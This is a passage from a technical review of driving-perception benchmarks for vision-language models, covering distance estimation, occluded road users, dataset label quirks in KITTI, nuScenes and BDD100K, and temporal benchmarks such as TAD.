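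The trained model has only three billion parameters, but training raised its score on distance ranges from 28% to 70%. Single images therefore often contain enough information to choose the right range, and the other models failed to use it. However, the training and test images came from the same cars, so the model may have learned the scale of those particular cameras. A test on KITTI images would show whether the skill transfers.

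Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *NuScenes-SpatialQA*, asked six open models for numerical distances. They generated about 3.5 million questions from 150 nuScenes scenes and took the correct answers from the 3D boxes. When asked how far apart two objects were, the models came within 25% of the true distance in 6.4% to 13.7% of cases.

Estimating the distance between two cars to within 25% is hard from one image. If the cars are 30 and 35 metres ahead, they are 5 metres apart and the allowed error is 1.25 metres. A 6% error in the distance to either car alone would exceed that. A person would often fail this test too, so the result doesn't show that the models would be equally bad at judging the distance to the car ahead.

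The models also scored between 49.8% and 54.6% on whether one object was to the left or right of another, which requires no depth information. Perhaps they often failed to find the correct objects, which the questions identify by captions that another model wrote. *OmniSpace* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing a coloured box around each object in the image.

Some results in NuScenes-SpatialQA suggest other failures. Qwen2.5-VL estimated lengths to within 25% in 82.8% of cases, but it could have done this from memory, since most cars are 4 to 5 metres long. Its average error for height was 45 metres, so it probably mixed up its units. Larger versions of LLaVA did no better on numerical questions than smaller ones. A model might also give the same few distances whatever the image shows, and *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) includes a measure of this in its test design.

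Distance also makes objects harder to recognise. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) asked people and models simple questions about objects 5 to 50 metres away in single images from nuScenes and a simulator. The 23 people answered 62 questions each and averaged 84.7%, compared with 59.4% for the best small models and 66.1% for the much larger InternVL3-78B. On several tasks, such as detecting a pedestrian, the models' accuracy fell steadily with distance.

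In one task, models had to say whether a person in a nuScenes image was walking left or right. Every model scored close to 50%, even when the person was 5 metres away, while humans scored 92%. Humans could do the task from a still image, so the failure here comes from the models rather than the lack of lidar or radar.

A follow-up study, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause inside small models. It used pairs of simulated images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained simple classifiers to detect the difference from the model's internal activations. Sometimes the classifier succeeded but the model still answered wrongly, so the model had the information but didn't use it. The classifiers detected the difference less reliably as objects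 got farther away.

Newer models can do better. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports that training for driving cut the model's error by 40.9% on Ego3D, a benchmark that includes distance estimation. The Qwen team attributes this to the model's use of familiar spacings, such as those between parked cars, lane dashes or streetlights, rather than precise geometry. This applies the size formula to a lane dash instead of a pedestrian, and it would presumably work less well on a road without markings.

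### Cars that drive on cameras alone

Some cars, most famously Tesla's, drive without lidar or radar, and people also drive without range sensors. One could therefore argue that image-only benchmarks give a model the same evidence that a real car has.

A driving test doesn't have to include lidar, but one front-facing still is not enough to test a camera-only car. Such a car records video from several cameras, including ones that cover the sides and rear. It also measures its own speed, so it can calculate distances to stationary objects from successive images and track how quickly other cars approach. A benchmark for such a car should supply the same inputs. nuScenes contains all of them, whereas BDD100K has video only from the front.

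The evaluator should still use lidar, where it is available, to set the correct distances for scoring a camera-only car. The car has to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, and lidar measures the distance to that pedestrian more accurately than a camera does.

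## Road users hidden behind other objects

Lidar can accurately measure the distance to a pedestrian only if its beams reach them, and a parked van blocks the beams as well as the camera's view. Drivers cope with such obstructions by recognising people who are partly hidden, remembering people who have gone out of sight, and allowing for people who may be there but haven't appeared yet. A benchmark needs different inputs and a different answer key to test each ability.

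| Task | Example | What the model needs | What the answer key needs | Can one front image test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising | A cyclist's head and shoulders show above a parked car | One image | Labels for partly hidden objects, and a check that enough of each one shows | Yes |
| Remembering | A child walked behind a van two seconds ago | Earlier images that show the child, and the latest one | A record of the child while hidden, or of the child's return | No |
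| Allowing for | A van next to a crossing hides the pavement | An image of the hiding place, the car's speed and its route | The hidden area and a safe speed, whether or not anyone is there | Partly |

A single image can't test whether a model remembers a road user who is now hidden, because the image looks the same whether or not a child has just walked behind a van. The van itself is visible, so a model can at least point out that someone might be behind it.

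Labels showing who was present are a poor basis for judging whether a driver allowed for hidden people. A driver who slows down beside a van that blocks the view of the pavement has acted correctly even if nobody is behind it, so counting the decision as right only when someone was there would reward luck.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose the side of a parked van is 1.5 metres to one side of the camera, and its front corner is 20 metres ahead. A pedestrian steps out 0.5 metres beyond that corner, walking at 1.5 metres a second towards the car's path. The camera first captures the pedestrian where the line of sight past the corner crosses their route, at a sideways distance of

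y = 1.5 · 20.5 / 20 ≈ 1.54 metres

If the car is 1.8 metres wide, its path begins 0.9 metres to the side of the camera. The pedestrian has 0.64 metres left to walk and covers it in about 0.43 seconds. (This treats the pedestrian as a point. A pushchair or an outstretched arm would appear sooner.)

The keyframes in nuScenes are half a second apart, so one can show a van and no pedestrian, and the next can show a pedestrian already in front of the car. The images in between have no labels. Caesar and colleagues report that moving pedestrians in nuScenes average 1.3 metres a second. At that speed, the pedestrian would need 0.49 seconds to get from behind the van to in front of the car, slightly less than the time between keyframes.

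The table repeats the calculation as the car gets closer to the van. The last column uses the stopping-distance formula from earlier, with the same reaction time and braking.

| Van's front corner | Pedestrian first visible | Time until in the car's path | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m ahead | 1.54 m to the side | 0.43 s | 41 km/h |
| 10 m ahead | 1.58 m to the side | 0.45 s | 25 km/h |
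| 5 m ahead | 1.65 m to the side | 0.50 s | 15 km/h |

At higher speeds, the warning time hardly changes, but the room to stop shrinks quickly. A driver who waits for the pedestrian to appear before slowing down may already be going too fast, so the driver has to decide earlier, when the image shows only a van. A benchmark builder who searches the labels for visible pedestrians would skip that image and keep the next one, which tests recognition rather than anticipation.

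### KITTI and BDD100K labels

*Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, on cvlibs' KITTI website, defines three levels of detection difficulty based on size, truncation and the dataset's occlusion labels (coded 0 to 3).

| Level | Minimum height in the image | Maximum occlusion | Maximum truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly occluded | 30% |
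| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 25 pixels tall at about 48 metres, according to the size formula in the previous section, so even the Hard level leaves out pedestrians farther away than that.

People did not recognise about 2% of the boxed objects in KITTI's Hard set. The annotators drew 3D boxes with the help of lidar, so they probably found some of these objects in the point cloud. An image-based detector can't be expected to find them, so cvlibs puts the upper limit for recall (the share of labelled objects a detector finds) at 98%. It therefore gives the Hard results only for reference.

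A 2% error rate matters more when the boxes are used to write counting questions. If the unrecognisable boxes were spread evenly, an image with ten Hard cars would have an 18% chance of containing at least one of them. The answer key would then count a car that no person could pick out in the photograph.

The leaderboard for cars gives some idea of how much occlusion reduces accuracy with a camera compared with lidar. MonoSample, which uses single images, and SE-SSD, which uses lidar point clouds, have nearly the same average precision on Easy cars, at 96.45% and 96.69%. On the Hard set, MonoSample falls to 85.58% and SE-SSD to 90.53%. Each set's occlusion threshold is a maximum, so the Hard set also contains all the Easy cars, and both methods must score lower than this on the cars that are actually hard to see. However, some of the drop comes from smaller and truncated cars, and two methods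 are too few to compare the sensors in general.

BDD100K labels objects only as occluded or not occluded, so a car partly hidden by a lamp post gets the same label as one with only its roof showing. Evaluators would need to add finer labels to measure how accuracy falls as less of an object is visible.

BDD100K is more useful for testing memory. Yu and colleagues counted 49,418 occlusions in its tracking videos. A program can use the tracking IDs to find a cyclist who disappears and reappears, stop the video while the cyclist is hidden, and generate a question about where they went. The later frames show where the cyclist came out. BDD100K has no lidar to establish where the cyclist was in the meantime, so questions about an exact hidden position would have no reliable answer. A benchmark that keeps only the labelled stills can't include memory questions like these.

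### Visibility in nuScenes

nuScenes has a finer scale, but it doesn't apply to any one camera. The nuScenes tutorial, which expands on the dataset's official schema, defines visibility as the fraction of an object's pixels that are visible over all six camera feeds. It sorts the values into four bands, from 0–40% to 80–100%.

Suppose half of a car appears at the left edge of the front image and the other half appears in the front-left image. The six cameras together show the whole car, so it can be in the top visibility band even though the front image shows only half of it. A question writer who uses the band to choose "clearly visible" objects for a front-camera test would wrongly include this car. The writer can avoid this by projecting the 3D box into the front image and checking how much of it falls inside the frame and how much lies behind something nearer.

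The lowest visibility band includes both a car that is 39% visible and one that is completely hidden. Recognising the partly visible car is a fair test of perception, but a model can find the hidden one only by remembering it or guessing. Caesar and colleagues left objects below 40% visibility out of the training data for one of their camera detectors. This was sensible, but it also removed many partly hidden objects that a camera could have detected.

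Using visibility information can also improve detection with lidar. A lidar beam shows where an object is and that the space in front of it is empty, but not what lies behind it. In *What You See is What You Get* (2019), a detector that used this information scored 4.5 percentage points higher on nuScenes than the standard lidar detector it was based on. The gain was largest for cars that were 0–40% visible and smallest for those that were 80–100% visible.

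Current VLMs also have trouble with partly hidden objects. *BOP-Refer* (2026), which used general objects rather than traffic, tested how well Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could draw boxes around objects described in words. Their scores for 2D boxes were 14 to 21 points higher on objects at least 75% visible than on those 50% to 75% visible. Visibility had no consistent effect on scores for 3D boxes, apparently because the models were so inaccurate in 3D that even a clear view didn't help much. Only 50 of the 1,400 questions were about objects less than half visible, so the test is much less informative about heavy occlusion.

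### Objects that no sensor detected

The nuScenes annotators labeled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. As a result, some cars that are visible in the images have no label, and some labeled cars are not visible in any camera image.

In *Possible issues with annotations*, GitHub user vatsal-shah (2020) found examples of both after testing a detector trained on KITTI. The detector's average precision was above 85% on KITTI but only about 18% on nuScenes. A maintainer from Motional replied that several of the unlabelled cars had no lidar or radar points on them. He added that the lidar sits much higher than the cameras, so it may detect vehicles at the top of a hill that the cameras can't see. By the same reasoning, it may detect a pedestrian's head over a parked car, though probably not over a tall van.

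Another reason the maintainer gave for labelling hidden objects is that a box can stay in place while something temporarily blocks the view, such as when a person walks behind a lorry. The detection and tracking challenges drop every box without a lidar or radar return, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the same exclusion in the current rules. Fong and colleagues write that the team discards such boxes, but the other accounts suggest that some remain in the released files. Anyone building a benchmark directly from those files should therefore count the returns in each box.

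Unnoticed bounding boxes around fully hidden objects can do harm. *ePose* (2021), a paper on estimating the position and orientation of objects from camera images, reports finding many such boxes in nuScenes while investigating a training problem. The model was learning to detect objects that weren't visible in its input.

The persistent boxes are useful for testing memory because they provide an answer for the moments when a pedestrian is out of sight. But the annotators set only some positions by hand and interpolated the ones in between. If a pedestrian went behind a lorry and came out four seconds later, the boxes might show steady walking even if the person had stopped halfway. It would be fair to ask whether someone is still behind the lorry during those seconds, but it might not be fair to ask how far behind it they are.

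A road user hidden from the lidar and radar for the whole scene has no box. The absence of a box behind a van therefore isn't evidence that the space is empty, although a box there is good evidence that something is present. If a program uses a missing box to generate the answer "no" to "Is anyone behind the van?", a model that answers "possibly" would be marked wrong, even though that is the only answer the sensors support. Filtering out boxes without lidar or radar returns doesn't solve this problem, because the hidden pedestrian never had a box.

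### How *What's Hidden Matters* builds its test

Most hidden objects make no difference to a driver. In *What's Hidden Matters* (2026), Chahe, Naes and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute and Drexel University tried to find the ones in nuScenes that do, and tested whether vision-language models could identify them.

They first calculated a visibility score for each labelled road user,

v = A_visible / A_box

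where A_visible is the area in the camera image of the object's visible parts and A_box is the area of its projected 3D box. They classed anything with v below 0.4 as hidden. "Hidden" here means mostly hidden, not invisible. One example is a truck with a score of 0.15, preparing to pull out of a construction gate behind a flatbed lorry. The threshold is also slightly looser than it looks, because a box takes up more of the image than the object inside it. A motorcycle that fills only 70% of its box would have a score of 0.35 with half of it showing.

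They then measured how much each hidden road user would change the car's plan. They trained a planner on nuScenes that gives a probability for each place the car might be over the next few seconds. If A is the set of all road users and V the set of visible ones, the planning divergence is

PKL(V) = Σ D_KL( p(x | A) ‖ p(x | V) )

where x is the car's future position, the sum runs over future moments, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if the hidden road users make no difference to the plan. The importance of one hidden road user h is the amount by which revealing it reduces the divergence:

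Gain(h) = PKL(V) − PKL(V ∪ {h})

For the truck at the gate, the planner might plan to keep the same speed if it receives only the visible road users, and to slow down if it also receives the truck. Adding the truck to V brings the two plans closer together, so the truck's gain is high. A parked car behind a wall would have a gain near zero. In the validation data, revealing one hidden road user, presumably the most important one, typically removed 60% to 75% of the divergence.

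Chahe and colleagues kept the 1,250 two-second windows with the highest divergence, 1,000 for training and 250 for testing. Each window has images from all six cameras at three moments, one second apart, for 18 images per window and 22,500 in total. These images contain much more information than a single front-camera image, including how the scene changed over the two seconds.

GPT-5 wrote the reference answers. For each moment, it received the images and the hidden road user's true class and box. It then recorded what kind of visual clue revealed the road user, which camera showed the clue, what was blocking the view, what the road user was probably about to do, and the urgency and direction of the risk. People checked a subset of the answers.

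Lidar, human annotators and neighbouring frames may all have contributed to the truck's box, but the tested models receive only the images, without the box. GPT-5 could look for signs of a truck it already knew about, whereas a tested model has to find the signs first. If the images contained no sign of the truck, GPT-5 would still have had to choose one of four kinds of clue, and the answer key would contain a reason that GPT-5 gave only because it already knew the truck was there.

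A simple check would be to ask people the same questions without the box, then remove any questions they can't answer. Chahe and colleagues don't report a human score, or a score for GPT-5 without the box, so the highest score possible from the images is unclear.

### What the scores on hidden road users mean

Chahe and colleagues tested 18 models as released and fine-tuned 14 of them on the new data. The 72B Qwen2.5-VL did best without fine-tuning, with an average accuracy of 44.0% over seven multiple-choice fields. After fine-tuning, the 14B InternVL3.5 did best, with 59.4%, and even the 3B Qwen model reached 47.8%, more than the untuned 72B model. Chahe and colleagues conclude that training for the task matters more than model size.

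It's worth checking how well a model could do by giving the same answer every time. If that answer is correct in a share p of cases, its accuracy is p and its F1 score (which balances wrong answers against missed ones, weighted here by how common each class is) is

F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

Several published pairs of scores match this formula to three decimal places. For instance, the fine-tuned 1B InternVL model scored 0.548 for accuracy and 0.388 for F1 on priority, so it almost certainly gave every hidden road user the same priority. These pairs give a baseline for three of the seven fields.

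| Accuracy in % | Same answer every time | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, as released | InternVL3.5 14B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of visual clue | 71.2 | 64.0 | 79.6 |
| Type of occlusion | 49.6 | 62.4 | 63.6 |
| Priority | 54.8 | 36.4 | 55.6 |
| Class of the hidden road user | unknown | 51.6 | 74.0 |
| Camera with the clue | unknown | 20.4 | 46.8 |
| Class of the blocking object | unknown | 34.8 | 46.4 |
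| Direction from the car | unknown | 38.4 | 49.6 |
| Average | unknown | 44.0 | 59.4 |

On priority, the field most relevant to safety, the best fine-tuned model scored less than one point higher than giving the same answer every time. It led by 8 points on the kind of clue and by 14 on the type of occlusion. The model learned something about hidden road users, but some of the improvement from fine-tuning must come from learning which answers are common.

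Learning the answer format explains more of the improvement. The 1B InternVL model gained the most from fine-tuning, rising from 9.2% to 54.5%. Before fine-tuning, it scored 64.4% on the class of the hidden road user and zero on the other six fields, so it probably left them out or filled them in incorrectly. DriveMM, a model adapted for driving, averaged 0.1%, most likely for the same reason.

Chahe and colleagues also compared training on their selected windows with training on randomly selected hidden road users. Their selection raised accuracy from 40.5% to 54.3% for Qwen 7B and from 42.9% to 56.5% for InternVL 8B. They take this as evidence that training should focus on road users who affect the plan. But they tested both versions of each model on windows chosen for high divergence, which favors the version trained on similar windows. Also testing on randomly chosen hidden road users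 would show whether the improvement is general.

The divergence measures how a particular planner reacts, so if that planner has learned to ignore pedestrians at the kerb, a hidden pedestrian there gets a low score even when the situation is dangerous. The selection also covers only road users with a nuScenes box, which excludes anyone the sensors never detected.

Fine-tuning did little harm to other abilities. On a set of driving questions about mostly unobstructed traffic, DriveLM, another driving model, fell from 48.2% to 47.4%, and Qwen 3B from 30.7% to 30.5%. Chahe and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and that relying on one model for the answers may build that model's biases into the data. They haven't tested whether the predictions make a car drive more safely.

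The three moments in each window could test memory as well as recognition. If a cyclist is fully visible at the start and hidden two seconds later, a model has to use the earlier images to answer correctly. The published scores don't separate such cases from those where the road user was partly visible throughout. There may also be few of them, since 71% of the answer key gives the same kind of clue.

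### Black patches instead of vans

An easier way to test occlusion is to cover part of an image. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) placed black rectangles at random positions on street photographs from Cityscapes, covering about 8%, 15% or 25% of the image. They then checked whether models failed to mention an important class of object, such as pedestrians, and whether they answered incorrectly when asked if it was safe to proceed. Their results also include DeepLabV3+, a conventional network that assigns each pixel to a class.

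| | No patch | 8% covered | 15% covered | 25% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ accuracy (mean overlap with the true regions) | 77% | 66% | 58% | 41% |
| CLIP: left out an important class | 94% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| SigLIP: left out an important class | 92% | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL: left out an important class | 72% | 74% | 84% | 78% |
| CLIP: failed the safety question | 58% | 46% | 42% | 32% |
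| SigLIP: failed the safety question | 80% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2-VL: failed the safety question | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

DeepLabV3+ gets steadily worse as the patch grows, but the language models don't. CLIP does better on both measures with a quarter of the image missing, though the patch probably didn't help it recognise anything. CLIP and SigLIP match images with text and don't write answers, so Cheng and Li had them choose a fixed number of classes that best fitted the image. Covering a building could therefore move "pedestrian" into the list. Nearly all the omission and safety scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

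Qwen2-VL's results on the safety question come mostly from the scoring rule. Cheng and Li count an ambiguous or non-committal answer as a failure, and their program could read a yes or no in only 4% of Qwen2-VL's answers on the clean images. In one of their examples, a GPT-family model received an image with a large patch over the middle of the road and answered that it was uncertain because the patch hid possible hazards. Their rule would count this as a failure, even though it is a good answer.

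The omission score has a related flaw. Cheng and Li take the list of important objects from the labels of the original photograph, so if a patch completely covers the only pedestrian, a model that doesn't mention a pedestrian is marked wrong. As in *What's Hidden Matters*, the answer key contains information that the model didn't receive. A program could easily distinguish a fully covered pedestrian from one who is still partly visible, because Cityscapes has a class label for every pixel.

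Patches give the evaluator control, because the same picture is available with and without the obstruction and the evaluator knows exactly what the patch covers, whereas nobody can remove a real van from a recorded street. But a black rectangle has no position on the road, so it doesn't indicate where someone could step out or how far away that would be. It may even cover sky, where no pedestrian could be. A van can also leave evidence of a hidden person, such as feet visible beneath it, a shadow beyond its front corner, or another driver braking for someone the camera can't see. And because a van looks like an ordinary part of the street, a model has to infer that it hides anything, while a patch is obviously a missing piece of the picture. A patch test therefore measures how well a model handles a damaged image. To test occlusion in traffic, an evaluator could use a simulator to render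 the same street with and without a van, which would keep most of the control and also get the geometry right.

### Allowing for people who haven't appeared

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, define hidden space without reference to who is in it. On a map M, let O be the space that objects occupy and V the space visible to the car's sensors, both at a given moment. The occluded space is

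H = M \ (O ∪ V)

or everything on the map that is neither occupied nor visible. A parked van belongs to O and the pavement behind it to H.

This definition also includes everything outside the sensors' field of view. For a 70-degree front camera, H includes four fifths of the circle around the car even on an empty road. An evaluator interested only in space behind objects needs to limit M to the area the camera would cover if nothing blocked its view.

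Evaluators can check whether an AI identifies the areas hidden from view, even when nobody can establish who was in them. To locate these areas, Wang and colleagues suggest detecting objects with lidar and then tracing straight lines from the sensor to find where the objects block the view. KITTI and nuScenes include the lidar data for this, but BDD100K doesn't, so someone would have to mark its hidden areas by hand or estimate them from the images.

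Researchers who train models to map the space around a car usually leave hidden space out of the score. *Camera-Only 3D Panoptic Scene Completion for Autonomous Driving through Differentiable Object Shapes* (2025) describes the standard test on Occ3D-nuScenes, which divides the area within 40 metres of the car in each direction into small cubes and counts errors only in the visible ones. This is fair because models have no view of hidden space, but it means a model can mark all of that space as empty without lowering its score. The paper therefore also gives results for all the cubes. For safety, it might be better to add a third label, "unknown", and penalise models for marking hidden space as empty.

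The opposite mistake is to treat all hidden space as occupied. Chahe and colleagues describe earlier planners that do this, which can guarantee safety under their assumptions but often make a car crawl or stop in a crowded street. A benchmark therefore shouldn't give full marks to a model that recommends slowing down whenever something blocks the view, and it needs to include harmless obstructions as well as dangerous ones.

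Wang and colleagues seek a compromise by requiring the probability of staying safe to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small risk chosen by the designer. They simulate many approaches to a junction with a blocked view. In each run, the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into sight, then brakes hard. The share of runs without a collision is their estimate of the probability of staying safe. Their controller uses this estimate to limit the car's acceleration, and they tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator. The estimate depends on assumptions about how pedestrians behave at that junction. A photograph may give some hints, such as a school sign, but it doesn't show how likely a child is to run out.

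Front images are better suited to asking which object is hiding something important. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue*, asked VLMs this about recordings from two cars with 120-degree front cameras. The models received a conventional detector's list of the objects in the image, with their rough size and position in words. They also received the driver's intention, such as a left turn, which Drive-P2D leaves out. In one case, an oncoming car waiting to turn hid the lane behind it, where fast traffic might be approaching. On a motorway, a car in the next lane may hide vehicles farther to the left, but this doesn't matter to a driver who is staying in lane.

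Experienced drivers marked the critical objects in the same front images, so the answer key didn't depend on evidence missing from the images. Claude-3 found 83.3% of these objects, GPT-4o 80.0%, DeepSeek-VL-7B 63.3% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 3.3%. The models wrongly marked 2.3% to 8.1% of the other objects. All four detection rates are multiples of 1/30, so there may have been only 30 critical objects, in which case Claude-3 found only one more than GPT-4o. The models are now old, but the results suggest that VLMs could pick out a dangerous hiding place from a front image when a detector had already found the objects.

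Detecting a person hidden behind an object requires a view from another position. In Ma and colleagues' system, the car requests information from a second car nearby. In one staged scene, a red car was about to pass a black car that hid a pedestrian who was crossing in front of it, and information from the black car confirmed that the pedestrian was there.

Ma and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of frames in typical city driving contain a blind spot critical enough for such a request. A random sample of 1,295 images, the size of Drive-P2D, would on average contain about one such frame at most, so a benchmark builder has to look for these scenes deliberately.

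A model that names the van as a hiding place may still drive past it too fast. A benchmark could test this by adding the car's speed to the same image and asking whether the driver needs to brake. If the van's front corner is 10 metres ahead, the driver needs to brake above about 25 km/h, whether or not anyone is standing behind the van.

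## Motion, memory and the loss of video

Whether the driver approaching the van needs to brake depends on the car's own speed, which a benchmark can supply in a few words. The movements of everyone else on a busy street are much harder to describe in words, and a benchmark that keeps only one frame of a video loses them. This loss affects several abilities to different degrees.

| Ability | Example | What one image can hint at | What it can't settle |
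|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting motion | Is the van at the kerb parked or pulling out? | An indicator, turned wheels, someone in the driver's seat | Whether the van is moving |
| Judging how fast a gap closes | How soon will the car reach the lorry ahead? | The distance, roughly | Both speeds |
| Ordering events | Did the cyclist set off before the light turned green? | The present state of each | Which changed first |
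| Tracking identity | Is this the white car that was behind a moment ago? | Colour and model | Whether it is the same car |
| Predicting | Will the pedestrian step into the road? | Posture, a nearby crossing | Whether they are speeding up or slowing down |

Brake lights are a particularly good hint that a car is slowing. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at the same speed when the one in front brakes at 7 m/s². After half a second, the gap has shrunk by less than 0.9 metres and the front car's image has grown by about 3%, or one pixel in a KITTI image. Its brake lights came on at once, so a single photograph gives an earlier warning than comparing the car's size between frames. In their benchmark VLADBench, Li and colleagues treat brake lights, like open doors, as something to recognise, and test intentions and past behaviour separately.

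Brake lights don't show how hard a driver is braking, and at night they are easy to confuse with ordinary rear lights. *From Segments to Scenes* gives an example from nuScenes in which the model InternVL3-8B answered that a car with red rear lights had stopped. The car was travelling at a constant speed, which the model could have worked out from the ten or so frames it had.

People can usually tell which way a pedestrian is walking from their posture in a still image, but someone with one foot off the kerb may be stepping out or stepping back.

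### A closing gap

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and another car is 30 metres ahead. If that car has stopped, the ego vehicle will hit it in two seconds, but if it is also travelling at 15 m/s, the gap will stay at 30 metres. A single frame can look the same in both cases. In a KITTI image, a car 1.5 metres tall would be about 35 pixels tall at that distance, whether it was moving or stopped.

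Half a second later, the car that matches the ego vehicle's speed is still 35 pixels tall. The stopped car is now 22.5 metres away and 47 pixels tall, a third larger. The time left until contact is

t = Δt / (s − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two images and s is the second size divided by the first. Here that gives 0.5 / (1.33 − 1), or 1.5 seconds. The formula assumes a constant closing speed, but it doesn't require the car's true size, its distance or the camera's focal length, because these all cancel out. It therefore works even for BDD100K, whose lenses are undocumented.

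However, the growth of the image doesn't show whether the car ahead is moving. The image grows at the same rate when an ego vehicle at 15 m/s approaches a stopped car as when one at 20 m/s approaches, from the same distance, a car moving at 5 m/s, because the closing speed is 15 m/s in both cases. A model therefore needs the ego vehicle's speed to tell whether the car ahead is moving, but not to estimate how soon they will collide.

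Slow changes are harder to measure. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, its image grows by only about three pixels in half a second. The time to collision is then 5.5 seconds, but a one-pixel error would change the estimate to about 4 or 8 seconds. With images two seconds apart, the same error would change the estimate much less.

The images also need to come from before the decision. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, a car at 15 m/s needs about 31 metres to stop, so a driver who begins to react 30 metres from the stopped car hits it at about 14 km/h. A driver who first watches for half a second hits it at about 39 km/h. Real drivers don't have to wait, because they were already watching the road, but a model that receives only the current frame has no earlier images to use.

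### Frame rates and clip lengths

Even when a benchmark keeps video, the time between frames and the length of the clip limit what it can test. The table applies the stopped-car example to the frames available in each dataset.

| Frames | Time between frames | Growth of the stopped car's image by the next frame | Longest history | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI detection images with the three preceding frames | 0.1 s | 5% | 0.3 s | Last frame |
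| nuScenes keyframes | 0.5 s | 33% | 20 s | Every frame |
| All nuScenes camera images | 0.08 s | 4% | 20 s | One frame in six |
| BDD100K tracking frames | 0.2 s | 11% | 40 s | Every frame, in 2,000 videos |
| Full BDD100K clips | 0.03 s | 2% | 40 s | One frame in most videos |

Keyframes half a second apart can miss short events. Car indicators flash once or twice a second. At exactly two flashes a second, every keyframe shows the light at the same point in its cycle, so it appears always on or always off. Individual cars are also harder to track at this rate. A car crossing at 15 m/s moves 7.5 metres between keyframes, which is more than its own length, so in a stream of similar cars one may appear roughly where another was. A benchmark builder can solve both problems by giving the model the unlabelled nuScenes images between keyframes, while still taking the answers from the keyframes.

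Clip length limits which slow processes a question can cover. A full traffic-light cycle often takes a minute or more, which is longer than a nuScenes or BDD100K clip. KITTI's 0.3 seconds is too short even to show a lane change.

Evaluators often thin out the frames further, because a model can process only so much input at once. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (Sreeram, Aasi et al., 2026) gave three of its six models eight frames from each ten-second clip, or one every 1.25 seconds. In the example above, such a model would see the stopped car at 30 metres and again at 11 metres, and the next frame would come after the collision. Input limits can also reduce resolution. To fit about 40 frames into Qwen2.5-VL, *From Segments to Scenes* limited each to about 401,000 pixels, compared with 1.44 million in a nuScenes original. This roughly halves the height of a distant car in pixels and makes any change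 in its size harder to detect.

### TAD

*From Segments to Scenes* introduced TAD (Temporal Understanding in Autonomous Driving) in December 2025. The Huawei team used the 150 videos in the nuScenes validation set, each about 20 seconds long. Each video has about 40 frames, which is enough for only one camera, presumably the front one, so TAD shows change over time but not the side and rear views.

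nuScenes doesn't label what vehicles are doing, so the team had to add this. They divided each video into ten overlapping five-second segments. For each segment, annotators assigned one of eight actions to the ego vehicle and to other vehicles within 50 metres: driving straight at constant speed, starting, stopping, stopped, turning left or right, or changing lanes to the left or right. Software labelled vehicles that hardly moved as stopped. In total, the annotators labelled 4,481 actions. They watched the video next to a view from above that showed each vehicle's path. A gentle lane change is much easier to notice there than in the frames, so the answer key relies partly on evidence that the models don't get.

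A program then used templates to generate 5,861 questions for seven tasks, and people checked them. The team tested nine models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, three of InternVL3, and two specialist models, RoboTron-Drive and Cosmos-Reason. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. TCogMap is one of the team's two additions, explained below.

| Task | Questions | Chance | Humans | GPT-5-mini | InternVL3-38B | InternVL3-38B with TCogMap |
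|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a vehicle's action in a segment | 2,604 | 12.2 | 81.7 | 54.6 | 50.7 | 67.0 |
| Choose the action from a few options | 1,786 | 24.2 | 76.7 | 52.9 | 58.3 | 68.3 |
| Which action took the most or least time | 124 | 25.8 | 64.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 60.5 |
| Put a vehicle's actions in order | 80 | 30.0 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 55.0 | 72.5 |
| List the frames in which an action happens | 770 | 41.7 | 50.2 | 26.8 | 45.4 | 44.5 |
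| Which of two actions came earlier or later | 92 | 47.8 | 100 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 80.4 |
| List the frames in which an object is visible | 405 | 58.9 | 62.7 | 40.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 |
| Average | | 34.4 | 74.7 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 65.7 |

InternVL3-38B had the highest average without help, 18 points below the humans. The two specialist models scored lower than all the general ones, at 42.6% and 41.2%. All nine models are now old, so the table shows more about the tasks than about what current models can do.

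The average gives the 80 questions about ordering as much weight as the 2,604 about naming actions. People answered only a tenth of the questions in each task. Their 87.5% on ordering is seven right out of eight. Their 64.3% on duration fits nine right out of fourteen, with a standard error of about 13 points.

The two tasks that ask for lists of frames are the least informative. They are scored by how much the model's list overlaps with the correct one, and people scored only 4 to 9 points higher than a random selection of frames. The team suggests that people did poorly at listing the frames for an action partly because the correct answers cover whole segments, while people marked individual frames. Without these two tasks, humans average 82.0% and the best unaided model, GPT-5-mini, scores 59.5%, which widens the gap from 18 points to about 23.

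TAD also doesn't test whether models can judge how fast a gap is closing. *STI-Bench* (2025) comes closer, testing precise estimates of distance and motion with over 2,000 questions on more than 300 outdoor, indoor and desktop videos. Its error analysis lists a flawed understanding of change over time as one of the models' three basic limitations.

### Two ways to raise the TAD scores

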